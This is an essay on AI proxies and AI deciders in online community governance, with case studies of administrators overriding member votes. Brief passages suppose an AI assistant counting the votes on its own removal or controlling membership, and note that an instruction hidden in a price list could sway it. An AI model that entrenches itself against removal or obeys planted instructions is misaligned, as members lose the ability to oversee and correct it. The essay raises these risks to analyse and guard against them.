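To find out whether a proxy represents its owner, researchers would have to compare their votes. The owner could vote on 20 proposals, and her proxy could vote on the same ones without access to her answers. The most informative cases would be those where she disagreed with the majority, because a proxy that only predicted the majority's vote would get them wrong.

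### The pull of the default

Habermolt's records suggest that proxies do drift towards what the model would have written for anybody. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, where a score of 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own from saved notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the specific topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of them had substantial notes about their users.

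Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views. Similar writing also doesn't imply similar votes. Still, longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that a proxy won't improve just by collecting more of its owner's posts.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) build this pull into a mathematical model in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Each proxy starts from a default view of what people want and moves towards its owner's view as she tells it more:

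proxy's view = λ × owner's view + (1 − λ) × default

λ goes from 0, if a member tells her AI proxy nothing, to 1, if she tells it everything. The group's decision is the average of the proxies' views.

Suppose Alice wants 80 percent of the fund to go to hosting, Bob wants 30 percent, and the default is 50. If they vote without proxies, hosting gets the average, 55 percent. Now suppose Alice talks to her proxy at length, so λ is 0.8, while Bob is too busy to talk to his, so λ is 0. Her proxy votes for 74 percent and his votes for 50, so hosting gets 62 percent, which is closer to what Alice wants and further from what Bob wants than the result without proxies.

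Telling a proxy more takes time, so each member decides how much effort it is worth. Chen and colleagues find that people on opposite sides of the default tell their proxies more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. People on the same side are tempted to leave the work to each other. If Alice wants 80 percent and a friend wants 75, both may say little, and the result will move towards the default of 50, which neither wants. In the model, proxies never bring the group's decision closer to its members' wishes overall than direct participation does, though they can save enough effort to be worth it. The model has two members with a single preference each, and real users may be less calculating.

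If an AI proxy has no information about a member, it adds a vote for the model's default choice, whereas the tally would have stayed the same if she hadn't voted. The higher turnout may therefore only reflect the opinion of the company that trained the model.

Owners could correct this if they checked what their proxies did, but few of them seem to. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, though it seems unlikely that all of them had looked. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only what the agent writes in future. If the agent has already joined 50 discussions, she has to find and fix its opinion in each one.

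### Stronger and weaker agents

If proxies also argue with each other before they vote, some will argue better than others. To study this, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In each discussion, AI agents speaking for invented people divided a budget among four priorities for AI safety. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted.

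Agents had more influence if they spoke later or were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those on Mistral Large had less. If members bring their own agents, a member who pays for a better model or tells their agent to cooperate less may have more than an equal say, and the others probably won't notice.

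This doesn't happen if each proxy just casts one vote, which is a good reason to keep proxies out of the bargaining. The community could also give everyone the same model and word limit, but that creates a different problem, discussed in the next part.

Anthis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to argue for them, and giving their views to one AI system that decided alone. Participants rated their satisfaction with these at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively, and found the first two about equally fair. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

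These ratings are more favourable than the result of the survey in which only 9.5 percent of people said they would send an AI to a meeting in their place, perhaps because participants here had tried the agent and had nothing at stake. The ratings also measure acceptance, and a person can feel well represented by an agent that gave half her budget away. The direct discussion was an odd comparison, since the only other speakers were bots. When asked to choose between talking to other people and sending an agent, participants split evenly.

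### One model, 101 votes

Giving everyone the same model would make their proxies equally persuasive, but the proxies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. Proxies that share a model may not meet the second condition, so adding more of them could do little to make the majority more reliable.

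The theorem assumes that one of two options is right and that each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking it. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

If all 101 members instead copy a model that is right 80 percent of the time, each member is right much more often than before. But the group is now right only 80 percent of the time, because every member is wrong whenever the model is.

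Most of the damage happens long before everyone copies the model. In this table, members who don't copy it vote independently and are right 60 percent of the time.

| Members who copy the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 101 | 80% |

When 30 copies of the model vote, they almost control the outcome. If the model is wrong, the other 71 members outvote it only about 3 percent of the time.

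These figures assume that all 101 members would otherwise vote. If only seven did, roughly the turnout one estimate gives for DAOs, their majority would be right 71 percent of the time, and copying the model would be more accurate. The two methods are about equally accurate with 17 voters. This supports the case for proxies in groups where hardly anybody votes, but the advantage disappears if a community can get a fifth of its members to vote on their own judgment.

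The calculation also rests on two generous assumptions, that people judge independently and that they are usually right. Members of one forum read the same posts and follow the same few experts. If each were right only 45 percent of the time, the majority of 101 would be right only about 16 percent of the time, and they would do better to copy the model.

Proxies would do better than either if their mistakes were independent. A majority of 101 such proxies, each right 80 percent of the time, would almost never be wrong. Using many different models might help, but on Habermolt, the opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were as alike as those from the site's own agents.

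All of this assumes that the question has a right answer. Whether the site will fail without new hosting has one, but whether a gathering would be more fun than a moderator may depend only on what the members want. On a question of preference, a proxy is right if it votes as its owner would, and shared mistakes can still change the result. Suppose 60 members prefer hosting, 40 prefer the gathering, and 12 of their proxies vote for the wrong option. If seven of those proxies belong to hosting supporters and five to gathering supporters, hosting still wins 58 to 42. If the model is biased toward social events and all 12 belong to hosting supporters, the gathering wins 52 to 48.

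Copying a human expert carries the same risk. In liquid democracy, each member can vote or pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia studied delegation rules that use only local information, meaning what members know about the people they are connected to. They proved in 2018 that no such rule can guarantee both that delegation noticeably helps some groups and that it never noticeably harms large ones, compared with everyone voting directly.

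For example, everyone in a group may know the same expert. If she is right 80 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, each of them has a good reason to give her their vote. But if they all do, they replace the majority vote of a large group, which is very reliable, with one person's judgment. This is the same mistake as copying the model. A rule based on the whole network can avoid it by capping how many votes one delegate may hold.

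Later results are more hopeful. In 2021 Daniel Halpern, Procaccia and others showed that liquid democracy can meet both demands under several plausible models of how people choose delegates. In these models, better-informed people may attract more votes, but nobody collects too large a share. A popular AI model breaks that condition, because thousands of members can separately choose it, each believing that she has picked a personal representative. A cap on votes per agent won't help if all the agents run on the same AI model.

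### When the vote is still her own

An AI proxy's vote counts as the member's own only if she authorised it. Having joined the forum years ago or not objecting to a notice isn't enough. She should know which decisions the proxy may vote on, and the permission should expire, say after six months, so that the proxy doesn't keep voting long after she has lost interest in the community.

Her views also have to determine the vote. To test this, the community can run the proxy a second time with notes that support the opposite choice. If her notes favour the gathering, for example, the second set would favour hosting. If the proxy votes for the gathering both times, the vote came from the model. When her notes don't settle the matter, the proxy should ask her if there is time, and otherwise abstain.

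A member whose AI proxy votes for her needs to see the vote before the poll closes and be able to change it without explaining herself. Most people on Habermolt never revised anything, so a right to correct isn't much protection by itself. For routine votes, it may be enough to let the proxy's choice stand if she doesn't reply. For votes on spending most of the fund or removing a member, the community should count a proxy's vote only if the proxy's owner confirms it.

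Only the member should control the AI that votes in their place. If the site's owner runs one assistant that votes for all 29 absent members, she could change all of their votes with one hidden line in its instructions, and she could read how each of them planned to vote. Members could avoid this by running their own agents, but many would find that too much trouble, and the agents might still run on the same model.

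The community should publish the proxy votes separately. In the vote on the fund, that would have shown everyone that the assistant's ballots changed the winner. Even if all 29 members had authorised their proxies, the community could reasonably ask them to confirm their votes before it paid for a gathering.

A member may still prefer a proxy that uses its own judgement, just as she might authorise a well-informed friend to vote for her at a meeting. If she understands the arrangement, she has little ground to complain when the proxy votes for something she wouldn't have chosen. But she has authorised someone else's decision, and the other members learn nothing from that vote about what she wants. If most of the community did the same with one model, the model would decide the outcome of the vote.

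## Should an AI choose the outcome?

Instead of instructing 100 proxies, the members could ask the assistant to read the discussion and decide how to spend the fund. Unlike a proxy, the assistant would not be voting on anyone's behalf. When it acted as decider earlier, it picked the moderator. Since no votes would be counted, the choice could not be challenged or defended on the accuracy of the count. It would need another justification, most obviously that the AI chose well.

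### The argument from accuracy

The case for letting an AI decide has three premises:

1. Some outcomes are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote.
2. An AI system can identify the better outcomes more reliably than the voters can.
3. Whoever identifies them most reliably should decide.

Estlund constructed a similar argument for epistocracy, or rule by the people who know best, in order to reject it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher set out the argument's premises and asked what changes when people defer to computer systems instead of wise citizens.

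The best objection to an independent standard is that people disagree about values. Suppose all the members accept the assistant's scores, out of 10, for how well each option would serve two goals.

| Option | Keeps the site running | Brings members together |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 9 | 2 |
| Gathering | 2 | 9 |
| Moderator | 6 | 6 |

If both goals count equally, the moderator wins with an average of 6, against 5.5 for each of the others. If keeping the site running gets 70 percent of the weight, hosting wins with 6.9. If it gets 30 percent, the gathering wins. The members can't work out which weight to use by learning more about servers or friendships. Pournaras and colleagues make the same point about whole societies, arguing that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise and that any single goal is a gross oversimplification.

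Still, disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer. Nearly all the members would think it bad if the site closed because nobody had paid the bill. An independent standard therefore seems plausible when people share a goal and differ only about how to reach it. Few decisions are purely of this kind. A cheaper host might show adverts or sell members' data, so the choice would involve privacy as well as money.

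The claim that an AI is more reliable than the voters has a different problem, which is that it is hard to check. If the assistant predicts that the current host will raise its prices by March, the members can wait and see, but if it picks the moderator, they will never find out how the gathering would have gone with someone else.

Even when the right answers become known later, a track record takes a long time to build. If the voters are right 60 percent of the time and the assistant 80 percent, the community would need about 35 to 40 decisions to be reasonably sure that the assistant was better. At four votes a year, that would take nine or ten years, and by then the company that makes the assistant will have replaced the underlying model several times.

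The AI should also be compared with voters who have read its advice, since members can read it before they vote. Suppose the AI gives good advice on 80 of 100 decisions between two options, and the members reject its advice 20 times. They get 84 decisions right if 12 of those rejections were of bad advice, but only 70 if five were. Letting the AI decide is therefore more accurate only if the members are poor at spotting its mistakes, and a test against voters who never saw its advice can't show whether they are.

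People will also try to manipulate an AI that decides. A hosting company could pay for forum posts about a competitor's outages, or hide an instruction to the assistant in its price list. Voters can be fooled too, but a company would have to fool many of them separately, whereas fooling the assistant would be enough to settle the decision. On the other hand, it may be easier to protect one system than to educate 100 people.

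Estlund rejects the remaining step, that being right entitles someone to be in charge. Even a very reliable system needs someone to give it authority. In aviation, for example, international rules require pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller gives a conflicting instruction, because the system is reliable and there is no time to compare opinions. Its accuracy was an excellent reason to give it this priority, but aviation authorities had to make that decision, and they could reverse it. The same applies to the assistant, however good its record.

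### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher argues that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of decision-making even if the results improve. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. In his view, a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and relying more on algorithms makes both harder.

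Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Very different products end up side by side, so workers need the software to plot a route to the items in an order. They know what the system is for, and it is more efficient than the old shelves, but they can't find their way without it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible steps could leave people similarly dependent on software for public decisions.

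Danaher thinks that knowing a decision's general purpose is not enough, and that people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind it, though not every detail of the calculation. If the assistant announces that a moderator will "do the members the most good", the members know only the purpose.

He says it is hard to tell them more because companies and governments keep their systems secret, programmers often can't explain the rules a machine-learning system has developed, and each program interacts with many others. Language models have changed this problem since 2016 but haven't solved it. The assistant can give clear reasons for choosing the moderator, but it could give equally clear ones for the gathering, and those reasons may not be what produced its choice.

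A secret ballot doesn't reveal voters' reasons either, and the 30 members who chose hosting may have had 30 different ones. But anybody can see that hosting won because more people voted for it. A supporter of the gathering also knows that persuading two hosting voters to switch would have changed the result. She has no comparable way to work out what would have changed the assistant's decision.

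Danaher doesn't conclude that people should dismantle these systems. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom overworked officials miss. He also takes seriously, without endorsing it, Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions may protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudices. People have to weigh these gains against the loss of participation and understanding.

He doubts that human review can make up for the loss. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, to avoid significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But reviewers can't do much with a system they don't understand, and if only experts understand it, power passes to the experts. Giving everyone a personal AI to explain the other systems might bring the problem on sooner. Mixed teams of people and computers were then playing the best chess, and top players could hold their teams back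 by second-guessing the machine.

This objection seems strongest when a decision is final. An unexplained decision is objectionable largely because the person it harms can't contest it. Suppose the assistant refuses to refund a member's travel costs, but she can ask three other members to decide the claim again. She is in a much better position than if the refusal were final, even if nobody explains it. Appeals work less well if the assistant makes so many decisions that members no longer know what to appeal.

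### Who is above whom?

Christiano would object that the members no longer have an equal say, though in a sense they do, because none of them has any say. In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny gives another explanation of what is wrong with unequal power. He argues that people have a claim not to be anyone's social inferior, and that we need democracy partly because unequal power over common decisions puts some people above others.

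This allows a clever defence of AI rule, which is that an AI system is nobody's social superior because it isn't a member of society. Similarly, if a storm cancels the gathering, the members aren't the storm's subjects. An elected treasurer is a person with power that the other members lack, so the assistant might be better than the treasurer on this one point.

If the AI assistant's owner can add "prefer order to fun" to its instructions, members who obey the assistant are obeying her. The company that trained the model has also shaped its choices, probably without having heard of the community. Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the people behind the system. He replies that these people may stop understanding their system, and that even if they do understand it, power has still passed to a small group of experts.

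The members could try to avoid this by making the assistant impossible to alter, but then nobody could correct it. They would do better to control it together, with an equal vote on its instructions. That would answer most of the equality objection, though the AI would not have replaced voting.

### If the AI already knows how everyone would vote

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 short story "Franchise", a giant computer called Multivac predicts the result of the 2008 United States election, and its prediction settles the election for the whole country. Multivac already has nearly all the information it needs, so it selects one citizen, a shop clerk named Norman Muller, and uses his answers to its questions to work out the result. Muller never casts a vote, yet he ends the story proud that the citizens have exercised their franchise through him.

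The physicist César Hidalgo suggested something less drastic in a 2018 talk about what he calls augmented democracy. Each citizen would train a software agent on data that she chose to share, and the agents would vote on laws, like a senate with one senator for every citizen. She could approve her agent's votes one by one or let it vote on its own. Because each agent represents one person, that person can check what it did, whereas Muller has no way of knowing whether Multivac chose correctly for everybody.

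Suppose the community's assistant can predict members' votes perfectly. Without asking anyone, it announces 30 votes for hosting, 27 for the gathering and 14 for the moderator, exactly the totals a real vote would have produced. Anyone who cares only about results would say that voting was now a waste of time.

But the members can confirm that the assistant is this good only by voting. They could hold a real vote on one decision in ten, picked at random after the assistant had made its prediction. After about 300 decisions, they would have tested it 30 times. If it was right every time, they could be fairly confident only that its error rate was below 10%.

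Voting also gives people a reason to learn about the options. If members know that nothing they do will affect the outcome, fewer of them will read about hosting contracts, and after a few years the assistant will be predicting the votes of people who have stopped thinking about the question. Predicting how they would vote if they still followed the issue is no better because, as with proxies, nobody could check the prediction.

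Even if the assistant passes every test and the members still stay well informed, predicting their choice isn't the same as letting them make it. A bank may know for certain that a customer will accept a loan, but it can't sign for her. Her signature makes the debt hers, and until she signs she can refuse, even if a perfect predictor would know in advance whether she will. Similarly, members bind themselves by voting, and a prediction of their votes can't bind them.

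This matters more for some decisions than for others. Most members would happily let a good prediction choose the colour of the site's logo, but they should insist on a vote about removing the owner. She could reasonably argue that a forecast of members' wishes has no authority to remove her, whereas a vote under the community's rules does.

### Voting to stop voting

The members could also authorise the assistant to decide. Suppose 80 of the 100 vote to let it spend the fund and 20 vote against.

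People often hand over decisions like this. Two companies in a dispute can agree on an arbitrator, and the loser has to pay even if it thinks the arbitrator was wrong. The 80 who agreed to let the assistant choose have little reason to complain if it buys something they dislike. The other 20 never agreed, but if the community's rules let a majority decide how to spend the fund, they seem bound as they would be after losing any other vote. The assistant gets no more power than the majority had, so it can't make the 20 pay everyone's bills.

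A free vote can therefore give an AI's decisions real authority. The members owe it to each other to follow those decisions. If the member who holds the bank card refuses to pay for the moderator, she wrongs the people who agreed to the arrangement, whether or not she also wrongs the assistant.

Whether the members can take the power back matters a great deal. If an ordinary vote can end the arrangement, they have only lent their authority. A permanent grant binds people who join next year and never voted on it, and it binds the original 80 even if they later discover they were wrong about the assistant. John Stuart Mill made a related argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, because we let people make their own choices out of respect for their freedom, and selling themselves would end that freedom.

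Groups sometimes have good reasons to limit their own future choices. Constitutions protect certain rights from the current majority, and a community that panics easily might forbid itself to spend its last $1,000. People know what these rules are when they adopt them, but if they make an AI's power to decide hard to revoke, they commit themselves to choices that nobody has made yet. A software update could also suddenly change how the AI decides.

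A right to take the power back may also be hard to use in practice. Suppose ending the arrangement requires a majority of all 100 members, and 71 of them vote. The opponents then need 51 of the 71 votes, or 72 percent. After five years, nobody may remember how to pay the host, and the assistant may be counting the votes on its own removal. It would be safer for the grant to expire each year unless the members renew it in a vote run by a person. Expiry won't recover money the assistant has already spent, so the community should also cap the assistant's spending between renewals.

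### What Albania's AI minister decides

In September 2025 Albania seemed to put an AI system in charge of a large part of public spending. Prime Minister Edi Rama said that Diella, until then a virtual assistant on a government website, would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. He made it a minister in title, and parliament approved his new government on 18 September.

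Journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that it was still unclear a year later what Diella did in public tenders, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of Albania's procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

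The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wants to bring AI into procurement, but accounts of her timetable differ. On the government's news page, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026) gives the start as autumn of the following year. The headline of Abc News' *“Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026), published on 7 October, puts the start within the autumn. By mid-November Diella had presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Presenting a model is a spokesperson's job, and none of these reports describes a tender that Diella has awarded.

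Rama has also said that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him on this. It also quotes the opposition asking whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

The opposition took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The court found that Diella was a software platform without legal personality and that the president's decrees hadn't made it a cabinet member, as 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports. It said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility therefore stays with the official who legally holds that power.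 The court also said that public bodies must be able to suspend an AI system if its data may have been compromised, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

So the court's answer to the opposition's question is that some official has to be responsible for Diella's mistakes. However, it dismissed the case without ruling on the merits. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have ruled on the merits and that a minister has to be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility. By the majority's reasoning, officials can't hand their legal powers to software. Members of an online club have more freedom because they can rewrite their own rules.

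Albania also shows why it matters who runs the system. Rama said that technology has no friends, but its operators do. Prosecutors suspect managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and they have charged the agency's director. ABC Color reports no sign so far that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

### The engine and the steering wheel

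Vitalik Buterin proposed a middle position in his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People would supply a small amount of carefully considered judgement, and AI systems would make the many decisions needed to follow it. He thinks the rules of a lasting institution should be simple, open to inspection, rarely changed and free of built-in preferences for particular people or outcomes. In his view, a language model meets none of these requirements, so he would prefer a simple set of rules under which AI systems compete to make the decisions.

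One of his examples is futarchy, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. The members vote on a measure of success, and traders, who could be AI systems, bet on which option will improve it. Suppose their measure is the number of active members a year from now. One market estimates that number if the money goes to hosting, and another estimates it if the money goes to the gathering. The option with the higher estimate wins, and the organisers cancel the bets on the other. The members have to choose the measure carefully, because if "active" means logging in once a month, a site that sends people constant reminders will look like a success.

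Another approach lets people judge a sample of cases. Suppose members make 400 claims on the fund in a year, mostly for small expenses. Several AI systems each submit rulings on all 400. A jury of members then decides 40 claims drawn at random, and the community adopts the system that agreed with the jury most often.

If that system has ruled wrongly on 20 of the 400 claims, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it has made only one mistake, which could be a payment of $3,000, the sample has a 10 percent chance of including it. A sample is a good way to learn how a system usually decides, but members should check every large payment themselves.

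Judging cases can work better than writing down goals. A goal like "Help the site thrive" could justify any of the three options, and a member may not know what she means by it until she sees a claim she would refuse. But the system will copy the jury's prejudices too. If the jurors are harder on newcomers than on their friends, the system that matches them best will probably do the same in the other 360 cases.

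With either method, the members still have to choose the goals and say how much each one matters. They should also decide who belongs to the community, because an AI system that controlled membership could choose the people it answers to. The members should decide whether to expel someone or spend most of the fund, since reviewing those decisions later can't easily undo the harm. They also need to be able to end the arrangement without the AI's agreement.

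This could leave most decisions to AI systems, but few of the ones members argue about. The assistant could settle nearly all of the 400 claims. Members would still vote on the choice between hosting, the gathering and a moderator, because people who agreed on every score in the assistant's table could disagree about which of the three they wanted.

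## What authority does a community keep when an administrator can override its vote?

Suppose the community of 100 lets its members decide how to spend its fund. The assistant counts the votes correctly, anyone can check the list, and hosting beats the gathering by 30 to 27. The site's owner then uses her administrator account to close the poll without declaring a result, so the members don't get what they voted for.

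Cancelling a result is the most obvious way to override a vote. An administrator can also keep a proposal off the ballot, act before the vote is over, or set a turnout requirement that the voters will never reach. Administrators have done all of these, and some left their members with much more power than others did.

### "I'm the guarantor"

In 2009, the comedian Beppe Grillo and the web entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio founded the Five Star Movement, an Italian party whose members would make decisions online. One of its best-known slogans was "la Rete decide" ("the network decides"), according to Deseriis's *Direct Parliamentarianism* (2017).

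In March 2017 an online vote chose Marika Cassimatis as the M5S candidate for mayor of Genoa. ANSA's *Grillo drops M5S Genoa mayor candidate* (2017) reports that Grillo dropped her on 17 March and announced a new vote. He did so by withholding the party's symbol "as guarantor", according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Beppe Grillo toglie simbolo M5S alla candidata di Genova votata dalla rete*. He said that many people on her list of candidates had damaged the movement's image. When reporters suggested that he should step in only as a last resort, he replied, "There's no problem with the method, I'm the guarantor." ANSA reported that he also told members who disagreed to set up their own party. He then approved Luca Pirondini, who had come second.

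Cassimatis sued. Italian law treats political parties as private associations, and De Giorgi (2017), in *I partiti nel diritto privato*, points out that the few rules for such associations suit groups about as important as a bridge club. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the two sides disagreed before the hearing about whether the party's rules provided for a guarantor.

On 10 April the Genoa court ruled for Cassimatis and suspended her exclusion. Falletti (2017), in *“Regionarie” 5stelle*, lists the decision among several that the party lost, and explains the principle that a Palermo court applied to a similar case that September. Under that principle, members have no right to stand if a party leaves the choice of candidates to the discretion of an internal body. But if the party has adopted rules for choosing candidates, even sketchy ones, a member can go to court to enforce those rules, which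 would include a promise to let members vote.

The order legally entitled Cassimatis to the candidacy and the symbol, but Grillo had suspended her from the party, Blitz Quotidiano reported. She ran on her own list instead. She said the order had given her 90 percent of what she wanted, which was to show the whole country that the movement was run from the top, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Elezioni Genova*. Tp24 (2017) reported that the party split, which contributed to its defeat in Grillo's home town.

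Seven years later the members abolished the post of guarantor, which Grillo by then held officially. Giuseppe Conte, a former prime minister, led the party. Members first voted for the change in November 2024, and *Grillo asks to repeat M5S Constituent vote* (ANSA, 2024) records that Grillo demanded a repeat. The change needed more than half of the members to take part, so he urged them to abstain. Turnout instead rose from 61.2 to 64.9 percent, according to Gagliardi's *M5s, encore vote on statute*. Of the 58,029 voters, 46,747 (80.56 percent) chose to abolish the post.

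When a vote needs a quorum, telling opponents to stay home can defeat a proposal. Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 voters, and 48 members support a change while 20 oppose it. The change passes if everyone with a view votes, but fails for lack of a quorum if the opponents abstain. About 89,400 Five Star members could vote, so the quorum was about 44,700. More members than that voted for abolition, so Grillo would have lost even if every opponent had followed his advice.

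Grillo replaced the members' choice with his own in 2017, but in 2024 he could only make them vote again, which is a much weaker power. The members still weren't free of leaders, since Conte ran the party that held the vote and stood to gain from it. Grillo was also ready to go to court over the party's symbol, which he claims to own. A lawyer quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore, however, cites a 2015 ruling that a party's symbol belongs to the political community that identifies with it.

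### Petitions that needed a wizard's approval

An administrator can keep a proposal off the ballot instead of annulling the vote afterwards. This happened in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where users moved between rooms and talked by typing. It ran on a computer at a Xerox research centre in California, and at first its programmers, called wizards, settled every quarrel among users.

In December 1992 LambdaMOO's chief wizard, Pavel Curtis, announced that the wizards were "pulling out of the discipline/manners/arbitration business", according to the notice quoted in *The Government of LambdaMoo*, a Stanford University student project. From then on, they would act only as technicians. Within months a user was filling other people's screens with descriptions of sexual violence against their characters, and the community had no procedure for dealing with him. One wizard reluctantly expelled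 him. Curtis then created a system of petitions and ballots without putting it to a vote, because there was no way to hold one.

A petition first needed ten signatures. The wizards then checked that it was about a suitable subject, precise enough for them to carry out, technically feasible, and unlikely to damage the system or conflict with real-world law. If it passed, it had to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the average number of votes in past ballots. Users then had two weeks to vote, and the proposal needed twice as many votes for as against. If ballots drew 600 votes on average, for example, a petition needed 30 signatures and, at the same turnout, 400 votes in favor.

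Most of these grounds look technical, and users had good reason to want a programmer's opinion on whether a change would crash the system. But two honest wizards could easily disagree about whether a subject was suitable. They could also disagree about how much risk to the system to accept, which depends partly on how much they want the change.

The wizards eventually reached a similar conclusion. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997) reprints the notice in which they took their power back on 16 May 1996. They wrote that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be". Users had harassed them each time they crossed it. The wizards now claimed the right to reinterpret or veto any clause of a ballot that had passed. They would normally keep to the five grounds when vetting petitions, but they could refuse a petition for other reasons or change the grounds.

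The administrators gave a practical reason for keeping control. LambdaMOO ran on one real machine, and real people would be legally responsible for what happened on it. That is a good argument for a veto over anything illegal or dangerous. It doesn't obviously justify a veto over every decision with social effects, but the notice didn't limit the administrators' control to illegal or dangerous cases.

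The wizards offered users one new power, the power to shut LambdaMOO down. Any eligible voter could start a shutdown petition, and if at least as many people voted for it as against it, LambdaMOO would close after eight weeks. A rule change, by contrast, would need two-thirds of the votes and could still be vetoed. Few people who care enough about a community to want better rules will vote to destroy it, so the offer gave them little influence over smaller decisions.

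The Five Star Movement's screening was harder to check than LambdaMOO's. Deseriis found that members submitted 6,223 ideas for laws to the party's online platform between July 2016 and June 2017, and only 1,079 reached a vote. Members of parliament screened the ideas on stated grounds such as cost and constitutionality. Ordinary members couldn't see the rejected proposals, so they couldn't check whether those were mostly rejected on the stated grounds or because they were inconvenient.

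An administrator's veto can also protect people from unfair decisions by elected representatives. MediaMOO, a similar world at MIT, had an elected council that advised its administrator, Amy Bruckman. In 1994 the council agreed to exclude a user over accusations from LambdaMOO, where he had gone through a secret disciplinary process. Bruckman accepted the decision, then opened a public discussion, learned that nobody had substantiated the charges, and let him back in. This account comes from Stivale, who discloses that he was a friend of the accused man, so it isn't neutral.

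### A vote after the money had moved

Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. In March 2023 it gave more than a billion voting tokens to nearly 300,000 wallets, and the token holders became a DAO that was supposed to govern the network. One of the DAO's first proposals was a large package that included 750 million tokens, worth about $1 billion, for the Arbitrum Foundation to spend.

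On 2 April, while voting was still open and more than 77 percent of votes were against, the Arbitrum Foundation said the vote was only a "ratification". The Block's *Arbitrum sells tokens amid 77% disapproval, claims DAO governance 'working as intended'* (2023) reports that the foundation had already lent 40 million of the tokens to a financial firm and converted another 10 million into ordinary money. Nearly all of the 750 million tokens had been moved to a separate treasury, according to Blockworks' *Arbitrum Walks Back $1B Proposal*.

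The foundation called this a "chicken and egg problem", since somebody has to settle a few things before a DAO can decide anything. Every new institution has this problem, as Curtis did when he set up LambdaMOO's ballots. It might justify paying the first few bills without a vote, but it is a poor excuse for moving a billion dollars' worth of tokens before asking the owners.

Some ratifications are real decisions. If a treaty needs parliament's approval and parliament refuses, the treaty doesn't take effect. Members can tell whether a ratification is real by asking what will happen if they vote no. In Arbitrum's case, the foundation seemed to have no plan for that, because it had treated the decision as made. A vote like this isn't even advisory, because it comes too late to inform the decision.

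The foundation backed down within a day. It admitted that the package would probably fail and promised to split it into parts, hold a separate vote on the 750 million tokens, and report on its spending. It also began working on further safeguards, such as releasing the tokens over four years. But The Block's *Arbitrum to break up $1 billion proposal after backlash* (2023) notes that the tokens had apparently already gone to the foundation, which made it unclear what the new vote would decide. The holders had won some control over the remaining 700 million tokens but had not recovered the 50 million that the foundation had already used.

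### 300 million votes

Facebook once let its users vote on its rules. Under a system it adopted in 2009, a proposed change went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if more than 30 percent of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish this system and to change how it shared data with businesses it owned, such as Instagram. The proposal drew more than 7,000 comments, so Facebook held a final vote in December. About 669,000 people voted, and about 88 percent wanted to keep the existing rules. But Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million votes. Turnout was less than 0.07 percent, and the company made its changes.

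Facebook had good reason to expect this from its earlier votes. About 665,000 people voted in 2009, when it had some 200 million users, and about 340,000 voted in June 2012, when it had 900 million. That December, the company required more than 400 times as many voters as had taken part in any earlier vote.

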